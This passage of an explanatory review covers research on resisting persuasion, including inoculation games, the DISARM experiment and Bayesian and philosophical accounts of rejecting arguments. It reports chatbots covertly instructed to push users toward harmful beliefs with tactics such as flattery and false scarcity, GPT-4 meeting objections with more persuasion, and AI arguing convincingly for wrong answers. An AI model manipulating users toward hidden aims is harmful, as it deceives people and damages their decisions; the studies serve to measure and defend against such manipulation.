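| | Fakes called fake | True items called fake | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| Better at telling them apart | 68% | 23% | 1.21 |
| More suspicious of everything | 75% | 46% | 0.77 |

The suspicious player rejects the most fake news but has learnt nothing about how to tell it from true news, and now rejects almost half of what is true as well. In a study that showed people only fake headlines, this player would look like the greater success.

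Critics who re-analysed earlier experiments this way concluded that *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19, had mainly made players more suspicious. When the true and fake items were comparable, players judged more of both to be false and were no better at telling them apart.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) replied with a larger analysis of 33 experiments and 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. Both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes this as a direct rebuttal of the critics, whose re-analysis had covered only eight studies.

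The reply draws on more data, but it hasn't settled the matter. Another pooled analysis, of 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more sceptical overall without making them better at telling true from false information. With samples this large, chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, and the choice of experiments and headlines probably explains more of it. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the reply, have also helped to develop such treatments. This is no reason to dismiss their analysis, but it would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the treatments reached the same result.

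Even if the games work as intended, they may not prepare people well for persuasion by AI. They teach players to notice impersonation and emotional language, but the chatbots in the largest experiments persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims.

### A warning in the middle of the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested warnings that appear while an AI is manipulating someone. They recruited 488 Americans who wanted to ask a chatbot for advice. Each person rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and then chose a topic from those whose statements they had rated low. The topics included overwork, trusting companies with personal data, and using AI for mental health support.

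The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to move people towards a harmful belief about the topic. If someone asked about managing their money, for example, it might nudge them towards risky decisions. Before each reply, it chose at most one manipulative tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, from a list of 17. It also had instructions to back off when people resisted.

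All the participants sent between seven and ten messages. The 250 people in the control group had an ordinary chat window, while the other 238 used DISARM, an interface that showed them what the chatbot was doing:

- **A notice.** After the chatbot's third reply, the interface interrupted to say that it could be manipulative, and explained the features below.
- **Tags.** A small label under each manipulative reply gave the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social).
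- **Scans.** Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on the reader, and described the hidden aim it might serve.
- **A summary.** A report in the style of a nutrition label counted the tactics and hidden aims so far.

Smith and colleagues had tried an earlier version on 12 volunteers, who mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat because it was too much to read. So the final version showed short tags and let people open the rest.

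People in the control group moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and those with DISARM moved 3.3. The disclosures therefore reduced the shift by

(15.3 − 3.3) ÷ 15.3 ≈ 78 per cent.

The difference was 12.1 points after adjusting for topic (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). The true percentage may be higher, because no group had a harmless conversation to show how far these low ratings would have risen anyway.

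The reduction is much larger than the one from warnings of party bias, though the experiments differ too much for an exact comparison. Unlike a general warning that AI can be wrong, DISARM told people which sentence to distrust and what the chatbot's goal was. But this also told them, in effect, that the researchers thought the advice was bad, and some may have reported little change because that seemed to be the right answer. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so the notice alone might have produced most of the reduction.

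The disclosures also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with DISARM rated its intentions at 3.51, compared with 5.02 in the control group, and its ethics at 2.81, compared with 4.59. The gap was smaller for their intention to act on its advice, at 3.23 compared with 4.24. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, which for the control group meant more confidence in a belief the chatbot had pushed on them.

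### What people wrote back

Smith and colleagues then classified all 1,927 messages from the people who used DISARM, placing some in more than one category. The last column shows the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the share of a person's messages in each category and their shift towards the harmful belief.

| Response | Example | Share of messages | Correlation with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pushback | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" | 40.5% | +0.28 |
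| Rebutting the content | "Provide citations." | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirecting the chatbot | "what are the other ways?" | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Expressing disbelief, unease or anger | "I am not sure I believe you" | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Confronting its intent | "are you trying to manipulate me" | 4.6% | −0.08 (not significant) |

People challenged the chatbot's statements about six times as often as its motives, even though the interface kept pointing to those motives. The 40.5 per cent without pushback is less surprising given that the notice appeared only after the third reply. The average conversation had about eight messages from the user, so more than a third of the messages came before any warning. Nobody classified the control group's messages, so the experiment can't show whether DISARM made people push back more.

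Smith and colleagues did not assign the responses, so the correlations in the last column don't show which defences work best. As in the earlier studies of counterarguing, people who are hard to persuade probably object more anyway. Being persuaded can also reduce objections, because someone the chatbot has already convinced has nothing left to object to. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when people resisted, so those who objected may have faced less manipulation.

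The correlations are also weak. Squaring the strongest gives 0.08, so the share of messages without pushback accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in how far people moved. The result for redirecting the chatbot disappeared when the researchers used a rank-based method. Nearly every message was placed in only one category, so a person with a larger share of rebuttals had a smaller share of other kinds of message. The five correlations are therefore not five separate pieces of evidence.

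An experiment could settle the question by giving one group a button to request the other side of the argument, a second group a button to demand evidence, and a third group no button. The chatbot would have to respond to each button in a fixed way. Otherwise, the experiment could not separate the effect of the user's defence from the effect of the chatbot's reaction.

### The chatbot that informed on itself

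DISARM could identify the tactic in each reply because it had access to the chatbot's plan. The company behind a manipulative chatbot is unlikely to share that plan, so a version for real use would have to detect manipulation from the text. Smith and colleagues tried this with 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.35 to 0.49 between two of the researchers, and 0.01 to 0.11 between a language model and those researchers.

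The human figure is more troubling because it suggests that the text often doesn't show whether a reply is manipulative. "Many people in your position invest in this fund" could be useful information or social pressure, depending on why the chatbot wrote it. Even a better classifier can't detect an intention that doesn't show in the words.

An imperfect detector would also tag some honest replies. The experiment had no honest chatbot, so nobody knows whether people with DISARM would reject good advice that was wrongly tagged, or trust a manipulative reply more because it had no tag. In terms of signal detection theory, the study measured how well people resisted manipulative replies, but not how well they could distinguish them from honest ones.

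People's trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups. For example, agreement that assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 to 4.52 in the control group and from 4.83 to 4.26 with DISARM. The belief that assistants have users' interests at heart fell reliably only with DISARM, from 4.61 to 4.18. Participants gave the later ratings after the researchers had told both groups about the hidden aim, which may explain much of the fall. Learning that one chatbot has deceived you is a fair reason to trust others somewhat less, but honest assistants would lose some trust as well.

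### Acting out a language model's training

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to prepare people by teaching them how a language model learns to write as it does. In LLMimic, a game that takes about 15 minutes, the player acts as the model. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally pick whichever of two acceptable answers a scoring system rates higher. These steps are simplified versions of the stages developers use to train chatbots. Some of the examples showed how a model learns to use emotional appeals or tailor a message to its reader.

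In December 2025, 274 Americans played LLMimic or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked with one of three chatbots. The first asked them to donate to Save the Children, the second tried to get money from them without naming a cause, and the third helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". Participants spent no real money, but the researchers asked them to behave as if they would.

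| Chatbot | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The researchers report that LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. The share of people persuaded was 11.2 percentage points lower with LLMimic, or about 19 per cent below the rate without it, so the 42 per cent figure isn't the proportion of people it protected who would otherwise have given in. Part of the 11.2-point gap arose because more of the LLMimic players happened to meet the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, which persuaded the fewest people. The average of the gaps for the three chatbots is 9.4 points.

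The evidence is also thin. The overall effect was barely statistically significant in the main analysis and narrowly missed significance in another, and the effect was not significant for any chatbot separately. People who had played LLMimic said they understood AI better, but this did not explain why they were harder to persuade. The researchers tested everyone straight after the game, so it is unknown whether the effect would last a week.

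LLMimic reduced donations to the charity about as much as it reduced payments to the chatbot that was trying to take people's money (6.7 points against 6.2). Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may make people resist honest persuasion as well as manipulation, but they see a hopeful sign in how much people gave. Among those who paid, LLMimic players gave more to the charity than the video group ($72 against about $63) and less to that chatbot ($43 against $61). But only 11 people in each group paid the chatbot, far too few to show that the players had learnt to tell the two apart.

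### Asking the user or changing the system

These measures differ in how much effort they demand and in whose cooperation they need.

| Measure | What the user has to do | Who else has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation against an argument | Read or write a refutation, and repeat it as the effect fades | Someone who can predict the argument |
| *Bad News* or LLMimic | Play for about 15 minutes, then remember to apply the lesson | Whoever provides the game |
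| DISARM | Notice the tags and decide what to do about each reply | The chatbot's operator, who has to reveal its plan |
| A chatbot that stops when the user objects | Object | The chatbot's developer or operator |

Training is the only one of these that could help against a fraudster who runs their own model and won't cooperate. But people have to spend time on it before it can protect them, and those who volunteer for a game about manipulation may not be the ones who need it most. DISARM needs no preparation, but people have to stay alert through every conversation, and they may stop noticing the tags after seeing them many times. Smith and colleagues also worry that such an interface could make people feel safe continuing to talk to a manipulative chatbot when it would be better to leave. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show whether a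 warning makes people leave.

Smith and colleagues argue that resisting persuasion should not be the user's job alone. They want a chatbot to change its behaviour when a user refuses a suggestion, asks for balance, expresses discomfort or tells it to stop. It could, for instance, drop its hidden aim, present other views or pass the conversation to a different AI. GPT-4 did the opposite when consultants challenged it in a study by Kellogg and colleagues, answering their objections with more persuasion. Developers could test a model by sending it the same objections many times and counting how often it stops trying to persuade.

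Such a rule works only if people object. In the DISARM conversations, at most about 14 per cent of messages were of the kinds Smith and colleagues list as triggers. One such message in a conversation would be enough, so the rule would reach a larger share of people, but probably not those who thanked the chatbot and moved on. The rule would also have to require more than a pause, because the chatbot in the experiment already had instructions to back off when people resisted, and without DISARM it still moved participants by 15 points on average.

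A rule that is too broad would block useful persuasion. A chatbot that corrects conspiracy theories could hardly help anyone if it had to stop arguing at the first "I don't believe you", and a person who writes "Provide citations" is asking for more argument. One participant made a different kind of request: "Could you stop pushing the paid apps". An assistant can comply with that without retracting any factual claim.

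An operator with the access that DISARM needs can more simply block a manipulative reply instead of showing it with a tag. For example, if the chatbot's plan shows that its next reply will flatter the user into a bad investment, the system can withhold that reply. Smith and colleagues suggest this as a subject for later research. Blocking would protect people without requiring them to read warnings, but the operator would have to want to do it or be required to by law.

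## When is it reasonable to reject an argument you cannot answer?

No warning or training can prepare people for every argument, so they will sometimes find nothing wrong with one and still not believe its conclusion. Keeping their view can be reasonable, even if it looks stubborn, when the argument would have seemed almost as convincing had its conclusion been false.

### What a convincing case is worth

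Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The earlier calculation about a manufacturer's chatbot that calls all its bacon safe was an example. For an argument, the rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of a convincing case if the claim is true ÷ chance of a convincing case if it is false).

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 20 per cent likely to be true, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A friend then makes a convincing case for it. If the friend could do this for 80 per cent of true claims but only 20 per cent of false ones, the new odds are

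0.25 × (0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1,

and the person should now think the claim 50 per cent likely.

Now suppose the same case comes from a persuader who can argue for almost anything, and who sounds convincing on 95 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones. The new odds are

0.25 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.264,

which is a probability of 0.264 ÷ 1.264, or about 21 per cent. The person has heard the same words but should hardly change their mind. They would learn more if this persuader failed to convince them. The odds would then be 0.25 × (0.05 ÷ 0.10) = 0.125, and their belief should fall to about 11 per cent.

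These figures are invented, but the experiment on AI assistants that are consistently wrong gives a rough idea of real ones. The AI in that experiment won 82 per cent of its arguments for true answers and 60 per cent of its arguments for false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Being convinced by it was therefore weak evidence that it was right, enough to raise a person's confidence in its answer from 20 per cent to about 25.

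As with the manufacturer's chatbot, any fact in the argument that the person can check is separate evidence and may be strong.

### When uneven scrutiny is reasonable

The students in Taber and Lodge's experiment looked harder for flaws in arguments they disagreed with. Bayes' rule shows why this can make sense. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of a claim. Suppose also that half the studies of it are sound and always get the right answer, while the other half are flawed and get it right only half the time.

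| The study's result | Chance that the study is flawed | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 36% | 96% |
| Contradicts the claim | 83% | 75% |

Someone with time to check only one study should check the one that contradicts the claim, because it is more likely to be flawed. But until they find a flaw, they should lower their confidence to 75 per cent. If they read one study that supports the claim and one that contradicts it, they should end up back at 90 per cent, whichever they read first.

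This makes bias hard to detect, because people who start with different beliefs should judge the same study differently, whatever they want to be true. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two common kinds of experiment for this reason. In one, researchers describe the same methods to everyone but change whether the result suits the reader's politics. In the other, they give everyone the same information but change which party endorses it.

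Both changes affect more than what people want to believe. A result that suits someone's politics usually also fits what they already think is true. A voter may trust an endorsement from their own party because they think its politicians are better informed. So if people judge the information differently, researchers can't tell whether a wish or a prior belief was responsible.

### Evidence that some bias remains

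In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) avoided this problem by using messages that should not have changed anyone's mind. He had about 1,000 Americans answer numerical questions on subjects such as crime under President Obama. Each person gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to judge which.

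Someone who thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely should expect the truthful source and the false one to send each message half the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so the message is no evidence of which source sent it. Yet people thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that did not. They also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true ones that corrected them. Thaler found the same bias in a new sample a year later. The bias is moderate, though, and real news rarely comes as a simple "higher" or "lower".

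PsyPost describes an earlier study by Tappin that separated what people wanted to happen from what they expected. Before the 2016 American election, some supporters of Donald Trump and of Hillary Clinton expected the other candidate to win. People changed their forecasts most when a new poll favoured the candidate they wanted, and there was little sign that they gave more weight to polls confirming what they expected.

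Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for bias with more realistic information by varying whether people received it before or after acquiring a motive. As with the two studies in the table, the order should make no difference to a person's final belief. But if a motive distorts how people take in information, it should have more effect when they acquire the motive first.

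Two experiments, each with 1,500 Americans, used real state ballot proposals. In the first, people learnt which party's politicians supported a proposal either before or after reading a reason for or against it. Their support was about 12 points higher when their own party endorsed the proposal than when the other party did, but the endorsement had no more effect when it came before the reason than when it came after. Party loyalty therefore did not seem to distort how they read the reasons.

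In the second experiment, the researchers assigned people to write an argument for or against a proposal. Those who argued for it ended up more favourable than those who argued against it, by about 7 points if they had learnt their side after reading the information and about 12 points if they had learnt it before. Knowing which side they would have to argue seems to have made people read more one-sidedly.

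The proposals had supporters in both parties, so partisans may have had little to defend in the first experiment. Still, the results suggest that arguing with a chatbot could protect someone's view partly by making them judge the evidence less fairly. Nobody seems to have tested this with people defending their own opinions against an AI.

### Finding a real flaw

In a 1979 study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty became surer of their opposite views after reading the same mixed evidence. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly asks whether this response can be reasonable. Later experiments with control groups have rarely found such polarisation, but his question also applies to a single person who examines unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones.

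Thomas Kelly imagines Socrates trying to convince Cebes that people have immortal souls. Cebes, who does not believe this, could reason that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. Or his disbelief could make him search harder until he finds an actual mistake. Kelly rejects the first response, at least in general, but defends the second. A mistake found this way is just as good a reason to reject the argument as it would be if a believer in souls had found it.

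People can also search harder for other explanations when evidence goes against their view. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, an opponent of the death penalty may wonder whether the neighbour is poorer, while a supporter may never consider it. The figures then give the opponent less reason to believe that the death penalty deters murder, because they know of another plausible explanation. Two people can therefore have the same data and reasonably draw different conclusions. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* reaches a similar result mathematically, showing that even ideally rational people can move further apart as they learn the same evidence.

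But someone who looks for mistakes only in the other side's arguments will find them only there. Thomas Kelly accepts this objection for people who know they do this. He compares them with someone who has heard only bad things about a man called Leopold. That person can reasonably think badly of Leopold until they learn that their informant left out everything good. Similarly, people who learn that they have been checking one side's arguments more closely should become less confident in the views this has favoured.

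This defence also requires Cebes to find a real mistake. It does not help someone who has searched carefully and found nothing.

### The dogmatism paradox

Such a person might fall back on the reasoning that the conclusion is false, so the argument must be wrong. The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle in a 1972 lecture, which he published in 2011, as Rodrigo Borges recounts. It goes as follows:

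1. I know that something is true.
2. Any evidence against a truth is misleading, so I know that any evidence against this is misleading.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. I should therefore disregard all future evidence against what I know.

Each step seems reasonable, but the conclusion would allow anyone who knows something to ignore all evidence against it. Gilbert Harman, who first published the puzzle in 1973, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose Elena knows from her teacher that she has an exam tomorrow, and then a reliable friend says it is cancelled. She may no longer know that the exam will take place, so she can't use that knowledge to dismiss what her friend says.

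*The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (Simpson, 2024) describes an objection by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio to Harman's view. If Elena hears only weak evidence against the exam taking place, such as a vague rumour from a classmate, she may still know that it will take place. On Harman's view, she should become slightly less sure even though she knows the evidence is misleading.

Simpson instead rejects the second step. Elena can know about the exam without being in a position to know that all possible evidence against it would mislead her, because she realises that her friend could tell her something she could not reasonably dismiss. This is awkward because evidence against something true is misleading by definition. Elena would know that the exam will take place and see that any evidence against it must therefore be misleading, yet be unable to know that conclusion.

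The puzzle is less troubling in practice if belief comes in degrees. Suppose Elena is 99 per cent sure the exam is on, and her friend is 99 times more likely to say it is cancelled when that is true than when it is false. If her friend says it is cancelled, Elena should think the exam equally likely to be on or off. Under Bayes' rule, she could ignore her friend entirely only if she were 100 per cent certain, and people are rarely entitled to be that certain.

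### Dismissing an argument without finding the flaw

Jeremy Fantl accepts a version of the conclusion that Harman and Simpson try to avoid. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024) summarises his 2018 book, in which he argues that people can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even when they can't find a flaw in an argument against it. People who know the claim is true also know that the argument is misleading, and they should not let it lower their confidence. He gives the example of the ancient philosopher Zeno, who argued that nothing moves. People who could not find his mistake were still right to believe in motion. Fantl thinks the same can be true of beliefs about vaccines, global warming or who shot President Kennedy.

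He also thinks that amateurs can sometimes dismiss an argument more easily than experts can. An amateur should expect to miss flaws, so failing to find one means little. Suppose an expert and an amateur each think there is a 5 per cent chance that smoking is harmless, and read an argument that it is. Neither would find a flaw in a sound argument. The expert would miss the flaw in 5 per cent of bad arguments, and the amateur in 90 per cent. If neither finds a flaw, then by Bayes' rule the expert's belief that smoking is harmless should rise to about 51 per cent, but the amateur's only to about 5.5 per cent.

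These invented figures show that not understanding an argument can be a reason to give it little weight, but not that the amateur's original belief was reasonable. An amateur who started out 95 per cent sure that smoking is harmless would be just as unmoved by a good argument that it causes cancer.

The main difficulty with Fantl's view is that people who are wrong can feel just as sure that they know as people who are right. He replies that people can misapply any true rule. For example, it is safe to serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients could kill a guest by following that rule. This is a fair defence of the principle, but people also need a way to tell when they know something, and Fantl acknowledges that he says little about this in his book.

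Fantl also argues that people should often not engage at all with arguments they know are misleading. McCormick, in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, disagrees. She thinks people can engage with false claims usefully and without deception even if they don't intend to change their own minds, and that doing so matters when harmful beliefs are spreading.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

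Other people doubt their own judgement rather than the argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different history of the ancient world. Alexander found it completely convincing, then the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals.

Alexander escaped Velikovsky's influence by reading other unorthodox historians, whose theories were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. If five incompatible theories all seem proven, at least four are wrong, so seeming proven is a poor guide to truth. In the version on Slate Star Codex, Alexander says he now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and ignores convincing arguments against it. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness" and thinks most people are right to treat strange ideas this way.

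He justifies this with the same calculation as for the persuader who can argue anything, but assumes that false arguments sound exactly as convincing as true ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so people should ignore how convincing an argument is. But true arguments often have at least a small advantage, as they did in the experiment with the AI assistants. Several independent arguments, each with a small advantage, can add up to strong evidence, so refusing to change one's beliefs at all goes too far.

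The policy also protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the strange idea. He applies the policy mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also concedes that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

### Are people hard to fool?

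Alexander thinks that without such a defence, a clever talker could argue most people into anything. Sperber, Clément and colleagues are more optimistic. In *Epistemic vigilance* (2010), they argue that people have several mental mechanisms for judging what others tell them. Communication is valuable, but speakers sometimes gain by lying, so Sperber and colleagues think people need to be even more vigilant about others' honesty than about their competence.

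Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are hard to fool and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. People compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and judge the reasons given. In his view, they reject true messages more often than they accept false ones.

The weak effects of political campaigns support Mercier's view. But people who are usually careful can still make serious mistakes. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group of believers who shut out dissenters, and asks how people come to abandon their usual vigilance.

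AI may also remove some of the signs people rely on, such as a speaker's reputation. People in the experiments with debaters and canvassers could hardly tell which partners were making inaccurate claims. Vigilance can still make people reluctant to accept a conclusion then, but it is less useful for working out which conclusions to doubt.

### What refusing costs

Someone who rejects every argument they can't answer will avoid some false beliefs and miss some true ones. The quiz run by Schoenegger and colleagues gives a rough idea of the trade-off, with scores of 70 per cent alone, 82 per cent when an AI argued for the right answer and 55 per cent when it argued for a wrong one. If q is the share of questions on which the AI argues for the right answer, then

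share answered correctly = 55% + 27% × q.

This equals 70 per cent when q is about 0.56. If people reacted the same way whatever the mix, refusing to listen would be the better choice only if the AI argued for a wrong answer more than about 44 per cent of the time. An AI that is usually honest would therefore be worth listening to, even though it would sometimes mislead people.

The cost of a mistake also matters. It makes sense to act on a claim if

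probability that it is true > loss if wrong ÷ (loss if wrong + gain if right).

Suppose a chatbot argues that someone should have a mole examined. If an unnecessary appointment loses them 1 unit and catching a cancer early gains them 50, they should go if the chance of cancer is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. If the chatbot argues for moving their savings into an investment that could lose 50 units or gain 5, they should be at least 91 per cent sure of the gain before investing. Someone who thinks the mole has a 21 per cent chance of being cancerous, and the investment a 21 per cent chance of paying off, should see the doctor and leave the savings where they are.

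### Rules a person could follow

People can follow a rule that doesn't require them to win the argument, and the simplest is to wait. Waiting until the next day takes them away from the pressure of the conversation, and most good arguments will be just as good then. Waiting is dangerous if the claim is urgent, as with chest pain. It also doesn't help people tell good arguments from bad ones unless they use the time to look into them. The AI's effect on opinions mostly faded within ten months, but nothing suggests that only its bad arguments lost their influence.

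Checking facts independently is more work but can reveal that an argument is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of the claims made by an AI built for maximum persuasion would be inaccurate. Someone who checked three of its claims at random would find at least one inaccurate claim

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

of the time. It is usually better to start with the claim that the conclusion depends on most. The check also has to be outside the persuader's control, unlike the Arup employee's video call.

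Checking an argument won't reveal what the persuader left out. To look for that, a person can ask a different assistant for the best case on the other side. If that case is weak, the original argument looks stronger. If both are equally convincing, the person has learnt, as Alexander did, that convincing arguments are easy to find on this subject. They should then stay close to their original view.

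An AI can write a good case against almost anything, so someone who asks it to argue both sides of whether smoking causes cancer might wrongly conclude that scientists are still undecided. On such questions, the view of most experts is a better guide than a debate between two chatbots, because researchers have spent decades testing the claim. Experts can be wrong, but an amateur who can't fault an argument against them has rarely shown that they are.

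People also have to apply these rules to arguments they like. Someone who checks only unwelcome arguments will end up with the lopsided evidence that Thomas Kelly warns about. Setting the rule in advance helps, for example never to transfer more than £500 on the day somebody asks for it. The rule then applies to honest and dishonest requests alike, and the person doesn't have to judge a clever argument while under pressure to act on it.
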